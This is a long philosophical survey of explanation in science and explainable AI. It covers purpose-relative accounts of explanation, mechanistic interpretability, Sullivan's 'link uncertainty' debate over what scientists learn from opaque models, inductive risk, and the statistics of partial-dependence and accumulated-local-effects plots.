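Requiring a relation to be "accepted by current science" rules out the astrologer's explanation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this requirement is now most of what separates explanations from everything else. It is little help to scientists who accept the same theory but disagree about whether it explains something. Lloyd and Anderson also grant that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question about it, so a court physician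 in 1500 could have asked it properly. Hempel and Oppenheim had required true premises to avoid this result. Lloyd and Anderson answer that accepted theories are the only way anyone can decide which relations are objective. That may be so, but it concerns how people find out what is relevant, and accepting astral influence in 1500 did not make the planets relevant.

Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen has to limit $R$, because otherwise anything could count as an explanation. But then he has to admit that a theory can have an objective virtue besides fitting what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Lloyd and Anderson think both sides would accept and reject the same explanations in practice and differ only about what makes relevance objective. If they are right, a scientist can choose an interpretability method without settling the dispute.

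Relevance becomes an objective matter once someone has fixed the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the older theories can easily allow interests to decide what people want explained. They would be in trouble only if interests still decided whether a given account explained something after someone had fully specified what was to be explained. In the power station example, an engineer who wants to know why A bent and B didn't can free one end of A and heat both bars again. If A stays straight, the second support made the difference, regardless of what anyone hoped to find. In the Kennedy example, the astrologer's answer is likewise false if $R$ means "made a difference to the date of death".

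This rules out relations invented so that they cannot fail to hold. It does not list the genuine relations, and some of those are harder to test than others. For instance, heating the bars again would not reveal the function of the bend, because its function depends partly on what the engineers intended.

### What the answer is for

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers. The figure of 4 cm for the bend in bar A comes from a formula that falsely assumes the bar is perfectly uniform and its supports are perfectly rigid. The errors don't matter to a technician who has to keep the bar from touching a wall 10 cm away. But if an engineer wants to know why cracks form at the supports, treating the supports as rigid leaves out what needs explaining.

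The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues more generally that explanations serve particular aims, and that how much detail or idealization is appropriate depends on the aim. Her view allows many good explanations of one phenomenon without implying that all explanations are equally good. The rigid supports are objectively a good idealization for the technician and a bad one for the engineer.

Philosophers have applied the same thinking to explainable AI, or research on explaining models. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, divides requests for explanation into what, why, how and where questions. Someone could ask what a network that decides on loans computes, why it refused an applicant, how it turns an application into a decision, or where in the network a particular step takes place. Zednik argues that applicants, developers and others involved with a system need to know different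 elements of it because of their different roles, and that a method is suitable if it reveals the elements that matter to the person asking.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a person's role does not determine what they want explained. A loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan and also, out of curiosity, how the system works inside. Buchholz therefore specifies a topic $t$ (what to explain) as well as a stakeholder $s$ (to whom), and holds that people ought to adopt a method if and only if it furthers the end that $t$ and $s$ determine. The account also includes a goal $g$, the reason for wanting the explanation.

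An explanation of a refused loan can suit one goal but not another. Suppose the bank tells an applicant, "Your income was £30,000. If it had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." This describes how the model's output depends on its input in terms a layperson can follow, and it may help the applicant contest the decision. Buchholz, drawing on work by Karimi and colleagues, argues that it is the wrong explanation for an applicant who wants to get the loan next time, because it ignores causal relationships in the applicant's life. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 might lose credit for long service with one employer, and the model might refuse the loan again even though the bank's statement was accurate.

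The means-end rule is hard to disagree with, partly because so much depends on how the end is described. The rule does not rank two means that both further the end, and on its own it does not require an explanation to be true. Buchholz deliberately uses "explanation" for whatever the techniques produce, whether or not it meets a philosopher's definition. If the end were only to make customers trust a system, a soothing falsehood might achieve it best, so anyone who wants to exclude that falsehood has to include accuracy in the end.

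### Sorting methods by what people can change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, instead starts from the interventionist idea that causes are points at which someone could change an outcome. Yao sorts questions by whether they concern a model's workings or the people around it, and whether they concern a particular case or general behaviour. These two distinctions give four types of explanation, each with its own kind of intervention.

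| Type | What it helps someone change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The outputs of a particular trained model | Heatmaps, LIME, Shapley values |
| Expectation | The design of a model, to make its general behaviour predictable | Guarantees of robustness, models that add up the separate effects of features |
| Explication | How well a person understands an output | Better interfaces, tools for trying what-if changes |
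| Role | How people and institutions use a model | Human review, plans for regaining control, regulation |

The types call for different tests, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. A heatmap may correctly identify the pixels that influenced an output without helping its reader understand that output, and a clear, persuasive explanation may not match what the model computed. Yao therefore judges truth and understandability separately, and wants every explanation offered to users to rest on an accurate diagnosis. Yao compares today's methods to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recording is indispensable after a crash, but investigators also look at the crew, the maintenance and the operating procedures before they recommend changes. For this reason Yao would rename many of the methods "AI model diagnostics".

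The table leaves out interventions on the phenomenon a scientist studies. An agronomist who asks what would raise crop yields wants to change the soil or the watering, but all four interventions are on the model, its users or its place in society. Buchholz's framework has a similar limit, because the topics in its worked examples are all aspects of models. Either framework could include the phenomenon as a further topic or target of intervention, but the methods that suit the first four purposes might not suit the fifth.

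### Understanding as successful use

One response to this variety is to stop asking for explanations. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that neural networks do not fit the philosophical accounts of explanation and that the field should aim for understanding instead. He is arguing against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. To explain why a network assigned an image to a class, they would list all the weights, connections and pixel values and derive the output from them, much as Hempel derived events from laws.

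Páez objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of one network's weights is only a very long series of particular facts. By that standard, even the derivation of the barometer network's output is not an explanation of Hempel's kind. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the hidden weights, since many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This second argument is weaker, because a network in use has one particular set, which its developers can read from a file. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count complete knowledge of the weights among the advantages of studying networks rather than brains.

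Páez thinks a person's understanding shows in what they can do. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened if the input had been different, and may be able to repair or exploit the system. In an example Páez takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who says that carbon dioxide causes global warming has named the cause, but she understands the warming only if she also grasps how carbon dioxide leads to it. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test for understanding by giving people tasks.

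Páez prefers surrogate models, such as small decision trees, built so that their output $M(x)$ approximates the output $f(x)$ of a larger model. A surrogate is never an entirely true description of the original. As Cynthia Rudin has pointed out, a perfectly faithful one would equal the original, and nobody would need both. Páez accepts this and, following Potochnik and the philosopher Catherine Elgin, asks only that a surrogate be "true enough" for its user. Scientists should expect a detailed map of causal relationships, while a tree with very few variables may be enough for other users.

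The evidence Páez cites weakens the case for the rival methods more clearly than it supports surrogates. In one experiment, heatmaps of an image classifier gave participants very little help in predicting its output for new images. In another, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactual statements did no better on either test than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules did better on the first test but not on the second. Predicting new cases is close to what Páez means by understanding, so the rules failed on that measure too. Such tests are also too rare. Of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included a study with users.

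### Safety and the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue that, for some purposes, giving each user a small, tailored explanation is the wrong approach. They call the usual practice of developing many methods and matching each one to a context "divide-and-conquer", and they accept that it works for many narrow questions. But people who deploy a system whose failures could cause serious harm need to anticipate what it will do with inputs unlike any it has processed before. Testing cannot cover all of these inputs because there are too many, and explanations of individual outputs do not together explain the system as a whole. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires knowledge of the system's functional organization, meaning which parts do what and how they work together. They argue that researchers should gain this knowledge by looking for mechanisms, as biologists do in organisms.

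Their example of what can go wrong is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A heatmap could have shown that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Inside the model, researchers found units that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

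As evidence that such work is feasible, Kästner and Crook cite a study of the image network InceptionV1 that Chris Olah and colleagues published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. The researchers generated images that strongly activated individual units and used these images to sort the units of the first five layers into families. Some units seemed to detect curves. To check, the team showed them natural photographs, then artificial curves with various colours and fillings to rule out that they responded only to particular curved objects. The team also traced the connections back towards the input and found that early units detected simple edges, later ones combined these into lines, and still later ones combined lines into curves. Finally, one of the researchers followed this description to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded to test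 images in much the same way as the original.

That last step is strong evidence, because a mistaken description would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. But the description covers about 50,000 parameters in the early layers of one image network, and detecting curves is very different from being safe. Researchers have since turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread over many units. Kästner and Crook describe the *Distill* study as a proof of principle. They concede that understanding a mechanism will not allow precise predictions of everything a model does once people are using it, and that the work takes so many resources that it is worth doing mainly where the stakes are high.

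Safety may not require knowing the mechanism. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody knows how. Kästner and Crook could answer that patients usually resemble the people in the trials, while a network may receive inputs unlike anything in its tests. Their case is therefore stronger for systems in open environments than for, say, a model that reads one kind of scan from one kind of machine.

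### Interest, adequacy and truth

The claim that explanation depends on purpose can mean any of three things, and arguments for one are often taken as arguments for another. The weakest version is that purposes determine which explanations interest people. Every author discussed here could accept this, and so could Hempel and Salmon, because no theory of explanation has to change when one audience wants to know about the photoelectric effect and another about the bending of starlight.

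A stronger claim is that purposes determine whether an explanation is adequate. Van Fraassen, Potochnik, Zednik, Buchholz, Yao and Páez all defend some version of it. So do Kästner and Crook, who want an account of the whole system for the sake of safety but allow that other purposes need less. The claim is defensible if "purpose" covers the question asked and the standard an answer must meet. The formula with rigid supports is adequate for the technician and inadequate for the engineer, and either of them could show why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is natural to read van Fraassen as claiming that interests still decide whether something explains a fact after everything about the question is settled. That version is not defensible, because his main support for it, the story of the tower, only shows a change of question.

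The third claim is that the truth of an explanation varies with its purpose, and none of these authors clearly defends it. Van Fraassen requires a true answer to a question with a true topic. Yao keeps truth as a separate test, and Kästner and Crook want researchers to check a proposed mechanism against its rivals. Buchholz leaves the question of truth to whoever sets the end. Páez comes closest by not requiring an explanation to be true, but he doesn't claim that one statement could be true for a developer and false for a customer. Suppose a decision tree agrees with a bank's model on 95 of 100 loan applications. That may be good enough for a clerk who wants a rough idea of how the model behaves, but useless to the five applicants whose cases the tree gets wrong. They need different levels of accuracy, but the tree is wrong about the same five cases for both.

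## From understanding a model to understanding the world

Even a decision tree that agreed with the bank's model on all 100 applications would describe only the model. An economist who wanted to know which borrowers repay their loans would also need a reason to think the model was right about borrowers. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model while understanding less about the model than most people assume they must. She thinks the usual obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, not the model's complexity.

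### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan starts with a model that anyone can understand. Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard, left some squares empty, and applied one rule: if more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three match it and moves if only two do. Schelling repeated the rule until no coin moved. By then the board was segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay where they were in a local minority.

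The rule explains how the simulation works, but Schelling wanted to know whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. To answer that, he had to specify that the coins stood for people and the empty squares for vacant houses. The result is a how-possibly explanation. It shows how something could happen, but gives no evidence that it does happen that way.

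To explain why real cities are segregated, we need evidence that such preferences actually cause people to move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Schelling had no such evidence when he introduced the model. Two decades later, W. A. V. Clark tested it and found limited support for preferences being one of the actual causes. If the evidence had instead shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, even though the model itself would have been no different.

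How someone carries out the rule makes no difference to any of this. Schelling used coins, and later researchers used computers and various programming languages. Nobody needs to know when a particular coin moved. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program computes 7 factorial doesn't need to know which of two standard procedures it uses. Sullivan calls an unknown detail like this an implementation black box.

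However, someone who knew only that a program turns scattered dots into clustered dots could not use it to explain segregation. Sullivan argues that deep networks are not that opaque, because modellers know how they trained and tested a network, and heatmaps give them a rough idea of which features it relies on.

### Three equally opaque networks

To show that link uncertainty matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They used it to predict new diagnoses for 76,214 patients, covering 78 conditions from severe diabetes to schizophrenia, and improved accuracy by 15%. This shows that medical records contain enough information to help predict schizophrenia, but it doesn't explain why anyone develops it. Deep Patient also predicted uncomplicated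 diabetes poorly, though it should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test is weak evidence of illness. If they were right, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

Andre Esteva and colleagues trained the second network to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles in photographs. Its link to the phenomenon is much stronger, because doctors already had extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer and look at moles to decide whether to take a biopsy. They can therefore use the network to help explain to patients why a mole needs attention. But the link holds only for some patients, because most of the training images showed white skin and the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

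The link between model and world is weakest for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it could tell which was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used cues such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Other research also counts against the theory.

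The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence about the link matters. But as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out, it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. All three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them can't show whether opacity makes a difference.

### Whether scientists need to look inside

Räz and Beisbart then argue that opacity does limit what scientists can learn. They reject the comparison with Schelling's board, because anyone can write down the rule for factorials or for moving coins, but nobody can do the same for a trained network. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take $2^{784}$ forms, or about $10^{236}$, and the standard dataset gives the right answer for 70,000. Heatmaps don't help much, because each describes the network's behaviour near one image, and some widely used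 kinds failed tests of whether they depend on what the network has learned.

Their main worry is that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks still fitted the training images, which they could only do by memorizing them. Yet when trained with the correct labels, such networks learned patterns that worked on new images. Existing theory could not explain the difference, and when Räz and Beisbart wrote, theorists had explained it mainly for simplified models. Räz and Beisbart argue that unless scientists know why a network predicts well, they cannot tell whether it uses features that explain the phenomenon or accidents of the data. They suggest that a proof limiting how badly the network can do on new inputs would help.

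Such a proof might help less than hoped, because a feature can predict an outcome reliably without explaining it, as a barometer reading predicts the weather. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover cases where someone changed the feature directly, like days when someone set the barometer's needle by hand.

A defender of Sullivan could say that a network's use of accidents of the data is a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that the features a network uses, and how it combines them, are facts about the network, so scientists who reduce link uncertainty will usually come to understand the network better too. They also doubt that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. Schelling's model describes a way segregation could arise, but Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict disease, not how disease could arise. They accept that networks can suggest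 what to investigate and reveal correlations, and that this is understanding of a kind, but they deny that it amounts to understanding why something happens.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out what that would require. To understand why a thunderstorm occurred, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must accept it, have good reasons to, and be able to work with it, for example to infer what would have happened under other conditions. A weather-predicting network does provide an argument of sorts:

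1. The temperature, pressure and so on had the values $x$ this morning.
2. The weather this evening depends on this morning's as the network's function $f$ describes.
3. So the weather this evening will be $f(x)$.

The second premise might contain a law, a cause or a mechanism, but someone who has only trained and run the network cannot know whether it does. By contrast, the programmers of a conventional weather simulation built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe many other moving fluids.

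One apparent counterexample is a network that Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets. They used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". The transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested had none of this built in and did not yield the law.

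Beisbart does allow that scientists can learn about causes by experimenting with a model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger studied a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on global temperatures and on the influences that warm or cool the planet. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that humans caused at least part of the warming. Whether it does is a question about the link between model and phenomenon, so Sullivan's problem remains even when the model's behaviour is clear.

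### A missing link or a missing mechanism

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) argue that "link uncertainty" covers two different failures. In an empirical failure, scientists lack evidence that the model has any connection with the phenomenon. In a representational failure, the data or the model misrepresent what the scientists want to know about.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) largely welcomes the distinction and gives an example in which only representation fails. Medical researchers trained a network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The network was very accurate and classified patients with asthma as low risk. They were, but only because of how hospitals were already treating them.

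Whether this finding is good enough depends on its use. A hospital manager can use it to forecast deaths, as long as it holds for new patients and they get the same care. A doctor deciding who can safely go without that care needs to know what would happen if she withheld it. She could not learn this from the records of hospitals that treat asthma patients the same way, however many she collected.

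Shech and Tamir also separate details that never matter, like the colour of the ink on a map, from details that can matter, like the way the map's lines connect. Sullivan replies that whether a detail matters always depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the choice of programming language matters to an engineer studying why a system crashes.

A deeper disagreement is about what machine learning can help people understand. Shech and Tamir propose that it can help them understand the relationships among the features in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect a model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan objects that scientists use these relationships to find explanations, and that a model can lead them to an explanation it does not contain, once they have found outside evidence for it. Both sides agree that the model alone does not support a causal claim, so their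 dispute is largely about how much credit the model should get for what scientists later discover.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the gap. Schelling's rule needed evidence from real cities, but a network's dependencies already come from real data. Scientists usually lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. On this view, networks are phenomenological models, which describe how measured quantities are related but not why. A tide table compiled from past tides, for example, can be very accurate without mentioning the Moon. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that people build machine-learning models mostly without relying on the relevant field's theories.

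Better predictions may not reveal the mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when data contain many indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships. In the pneumonia case, asthma might protect the lungs, people with asthma might go to hospital sooner, or hospitals might treat them more intensively. Any of these could produce the same records, and a network could predict deaths equally well whichever was true.

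Jensen's account fits the pneumonia network well, since the dependency was real and only the reason for it was in doubt. It fits Goodfire's Alzheimer's classifier less well, because if the fragment-length signal came only from how the blood was handled, there would be no disease mechanism to look for. Scientists can be unsure whether a dependency is real as well as why it exists, so it makes sense to check that it holds elsewhere before trying to explain it.

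### The case for and against post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation adds another source of error, because the model approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) collects the main criticisms before answering them. Cynthia Rudin argues that an approximation gives no direct access to how the model works. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular attribution methods, including some based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn that doctors may read what they expect into an explanation and become overconfident. Researchers also rarely have a known correct explanation to check a method against.

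In reply, Oh argues that scientists have always learned from descriptions that are partly false, and offers two principles to justify this. Under "bounded factivity", researchers should state where an explanation simplifies and claim that it is true only within those limits. Under "mediated understanding", experts gain knowledge by turning an explanation into a hypothesis about the phenomenon and testing it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* similarly defends post-hoc methods against the charge that they only rationalize a model's outputs. Critics make this charge because the system that produces the explanation works quite differently from the model. If explanations are like idealized scientific models, this difference is no objection, because such models also misrepresent what they describe.

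Oh's evidence is a study of the pancreas by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in stained tissue and used attention and attribution to find which parts of the images mattered. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The analysis also led the researchers to examine fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. They measured the distances between fat cells and islets in micrometres, adjusting for each person's age, sex and body mass index and for differences between patient groups and staining methods. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues suggested that the fat cells might affect the islets through substances they release nearby.

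This is good evidence that post-hoc methods can lead researchers to something true about the body. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were accurate, because the measured distances would be just as convincing if the heatmaps had misdescribed the network. A shorter distance also doesn't show that fat cells are harmful. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case and having no way yet to measure whether an explanation stays within its bounds. The second problem is more serious, because a physicist who ignores friction knows in which direction the answer will be wrong, but someone using an attribution method often doesn't.

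### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan gives transparency a larger role in later work. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) starts from inductive risk, the idea that scientists may accept a false claim or reject a true one, and that the harm this could do should affect how much evidence they ask for. Sullivan argues that when the potential harm is greater, even if the question stays the same, researchers need more outside evidence that the dependencies in the model hold in the world and more certainty that they have described the model correctly.

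The reasoning can be put as a simple rule, though Sullivan does not do so. Suppose that acting on a claim has a benefit $B$ if the claim is true and does harm $H$ if it is false. If the claim has probability $p$, acting on it is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, or

$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}.$$

A researcher and a doctor need different levels of confidence in the claim that patients with both pneumonia and asthma would be at low risk even without their usual hospital treatment. A researcher choosing a topic might gain 9 units if the claim is true and lose 1 if it is false, so a probability above 10% is enough. A doctor thinking of sending such patients home might gain 1 unit from a free bed if the claim is true and lose 99 from a needless death if it is false, so the probability would have to exceed 99%.

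Sullivan applies this reasoning to the skin and face networks. People have used claims that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, so accepting such a claim calls for much stronger evidence than accepting that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, and for a closer look at the model. Wang and Kosinski's heatmaps showed that their network gave a lot of weight to superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. The network was therefore poor evidence about the shape of the face, whatever the truth about hormones. Studying the network itself revealed this weak link, which supports Räz and Beisbart's view that the two problems are hard to separate.

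Sullivan thinks researchers should use a more reliable interpretability method when the stakes are high, even if it needs more computing power. Rudin goes further and would not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. On both views, the potential harm affects how good the grounds for accepting an explanation must be, but not whether the explanation is correct.

### What would count as evidence

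Suppose researchers wanted to show that they had learned from the pancreas networks that nearby fat cells damage islets. None of these philosophers would accept accurate diagnoses alone as proof. Sullivan would look mainly for evidence outside the networks and judge whether it was enough by the standards of medicine. Agreement with other statistical models might establish a correlation, but a causal claim would need something like a clinical trial or a study that followed patients over time. Shech and Tamir would also treat it as support for the claim if several interpretability methods picked out the same features.

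Beisbart would want evidence from inside the networks as well. Researchers would have to show that a network computes something corresponding to the distance between fat cells and islets, and that it uses this to diagnose. They would also have to be able to state the explanation and reason with it themselves. Success across an extremely broad range of cases might suggest that a network contains an explanation, but Beisbart thought the range was too narrow for the networks of 2025.

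For Jensen, the important evidence would be about the mechanism, such as which substance the fat cells release and what it does to an islet. Under McCormick's argument, the evidence must also count against rival mechanisms. For example, diabetes might cause fat to build up around the islets, which would produce the same short distances. Oh would ask for a falsifiable hypothesis, a clear statement of its limits and a rigorous test, none of which requires a complete account of the network.

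These standards could lead to different judgments of the same result. An experiment might confirm that fat cells damage islets, but later work might show that the networks had relied on a quirk of the staining instead of the distance. Oh could still call the post-hoc analysis a success, because it had led to a hypothesis that passed its test. By Beisbart's conditions, the networks would not explain the damage, because they had never used the distance. On Sullivan's account, the evidence about fat cells would still be good, but it would no longer support a link between the disease and anything the networks had picked up.

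## Turning a scientific question into a quantity a model can supply

Mathematics can supply part of the link between a model and a phenomenon. If training goes perfectly, a model matches one feature of the distribution the data came from, and the loss function determines which feature. A scientist can therefore work out in advance which questions even a perfect model could help with. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that takes a question about the phenomenon and produces an answer with a margin of error.

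### Parts that represent and wholes that represent

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if every part of it stands for something in the phenomenon, as in Newton's law. Laura's linear model for predicting maths grades from Portuguese grades, $f(x) = 10.46 + 0.77x$, also qualifies, apart from a noise term that covers the variation Portuguese grades don't explain. She can therefore draw conclusions directly from its coefficients. The 95% confidence intervals are 10.05 to 10.88 for the intercept and 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope. Because the slope's interval is entirely above zero, language and maths skills are clearly associated.

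These intervals depend on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line, and the line predicts badly. Its average squared error of 16.0 corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points out of 20, and the network's 8.9 to about 3. For a fairer comparison, the published version of the paper adds a linear model that uses all the network's features, and its average squared error is 12.4. So about half of the network's improvement over the line came from the extra features and half from its greater flexibility.

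They call the network's case holistic representation, meaning that only the whole function represents the phenomenon. They doubt that the parts do, partly because some common training techniques work against meaningful parts. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, so the network cannot rely on any single unit for a particular job. Also, altering a unit that seems to track a concept often doesn't change the predictions as expected. This evidence is mostly about single units, so it counts less against sparse autoencoders, which identify patterns across many units. The procedure works whether or not the parts are meaningful, because it uses only the whole function.

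### What an ideal predictor represents

Suppose five students are alike in every recorded feature and get 0, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in maths. A model has to give all five the same prediction, $c$. The average squared error is 26 if $c$ is 10, their mean, and 30 if $c$ is 12, their median. The average absolute error is 4.0 at the mean and 3.2 at the median. Training on squared error therefore pushes the model towards the mean, and training on absolute error pushes it towards the median. For squared error, the general reason is that

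$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - c)^2 \mid X = x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X = x) + (\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] - c)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c$ is the mean of $Y$ among cases with features $x$.

An ideal predictor is a function with the smallest possible expected loss. Freiesleben and colleagues list the ideal predictor for four common loss functions. The last column of this table applies their list to the five students, with 10 as the pass mark.

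| Loss | Ideal prediction, given the features | For the five students |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean of the target | 10 |
| Absolute error | The median of the target | 12 |
| 0–1 loss, which counts wrong classifications | The most probable class | Pass |
| Cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the true class | The probability of every class | 80% pass, 20% fail |

The choice of loss limits which questions a model can help answer. An ideal classifier for cross-entropy would output each student's probability of passing, whereas an ideal classifier for 0–1 loss would output just "pass" both for a student with a 51% chance and for one with a 99% chance.

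### Laura's question, step by step

The procedure in Freiesleben and colleagues' 2022 preprint has five steps: formalize the question, show that it is identifiable, define a descriptor, estimate it, and quantify the uncertainty. The published version merges the second and third steps but keeps their content.

Laura wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. To formalize this, she lets grades stand for skills and asks for the expected maths grade at each Portuguese grade, $Q = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$, where $Y$ is the maths grade and $X_p$ is the Portuguese grade. She could instead have asked whether the Portuguese grade carries any information about maths that the other features lack. That answer could be no even if $Q$ rises steeply.

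A question is identifiable if the ideal predictor, together with some knowledge of how the features are distributed, fixes the answer. Laura trained her network on squared error, so the ideal version of it is $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. This depends on all the features, while her question mentions only one. The tower rule, which states that an average of group averages is the overall average if each group has its proper weight, closes the gap:

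$$
\begin{aligned}
Q &= \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_p\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p].
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose 60% of the students with a 14 in Portuguese study long hours and 40% don't, and the ideal predictions for these two groups are 13 and 10.5. The expected maths grade of a student with a 14 in Portuguese is then $0.6 \times 13 + 0.4 \times 10.5 = 12$. Laura therefore needs to know how the other features are distributed among students with each Portuguese grade, as well as having the predictor.

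The derivation gives her a recipe that she can apply to any model $f$, ideal or not:

$$g(f)(x_p) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_p = x_p].$$

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a recipe a property descriptor. It must return the answer to the question when applied to the ideal predictor. It must also be continuous, so that applying it to a model close to the ideal predictor yields an answer close to the right one. Without continuity, Laura could have an excellent network and still get a badly wrong curve.

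To estimate the curve, Laura needs enough students at each grade. She makes six extra copies of the data and shifts the Portuguese grades in them by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down, reasoning that students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. Then, for each grade, she averages the network's predictions over all the students with that grade, real and shifted. This gives her values even at a grade of 3, which no real student got. But a student shifted from 6 to 3 keeps the study habits of a student with a 6, so the ends of the curve partly describe students nearer the middle.

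Her answer can be wrong for two reasons. The network is not the ideal predictor (model error), and she averages its predictions over only a finite number of students (estimation error). To estimate how much the curve varies, she repeatedly resamples the students, retrains the network and redraws the curve. The resulting 95% bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, where the curve rises. Outside that range they are so wide that the true value could be far from the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the averaging. Freiesleben and colleagues warn that resampling may make the bands too narrow.

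### Three kinds of effect curve

Laura's curve is a conditional partial dependence plot. The ordinary partial dependence plot, which is older and more popular, gives every student the same value of the chosen feature $X_j$, leaves all their other features alone and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x, X_{-j})].$$

If 40% of all students study long hours, the ordinary curve at a Portuguese grade of 14 is $0.4 \times 13 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 11.5$, while the conditional curve is 12. The two differ because students who are good at Portuguese are more likely to study long hours.

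Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced a third kind, accumulated local effects. The analyst cuts the range of the feature into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_K$. For each example in an interval, she computes how much the prediction changes when only the chosen feature moves from the lower edge to the upper one. She averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from the left:

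$$\mathrm{ALE}(x) = \sum_{k \le k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)})\big] - \text{constant}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples in interval $k$, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant centres the curve on zero.

Apley compares the three on 200 simulated points where $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$ and the two features are nearly equal. When $X_1$ goes from 0.2 to 0.8, its own term adds 0.6. The conditional curve rises by about 1.2 because $X_2$ also increases, and its square adds another 0.6. Accumulated local effects give the correct 0.6 because the $X_2^2$ term is the same at both edges of an interval and cancels. The ordinary curve would also give 0.6 if the model were exactly right, but Apley used a decision tree with 100 leaves. At $X_1 = 0.2$, the ordinary curve includes predictions for large values of $X_2$.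 That combination never occurred in the data, and the tree's predictions there were far too high.

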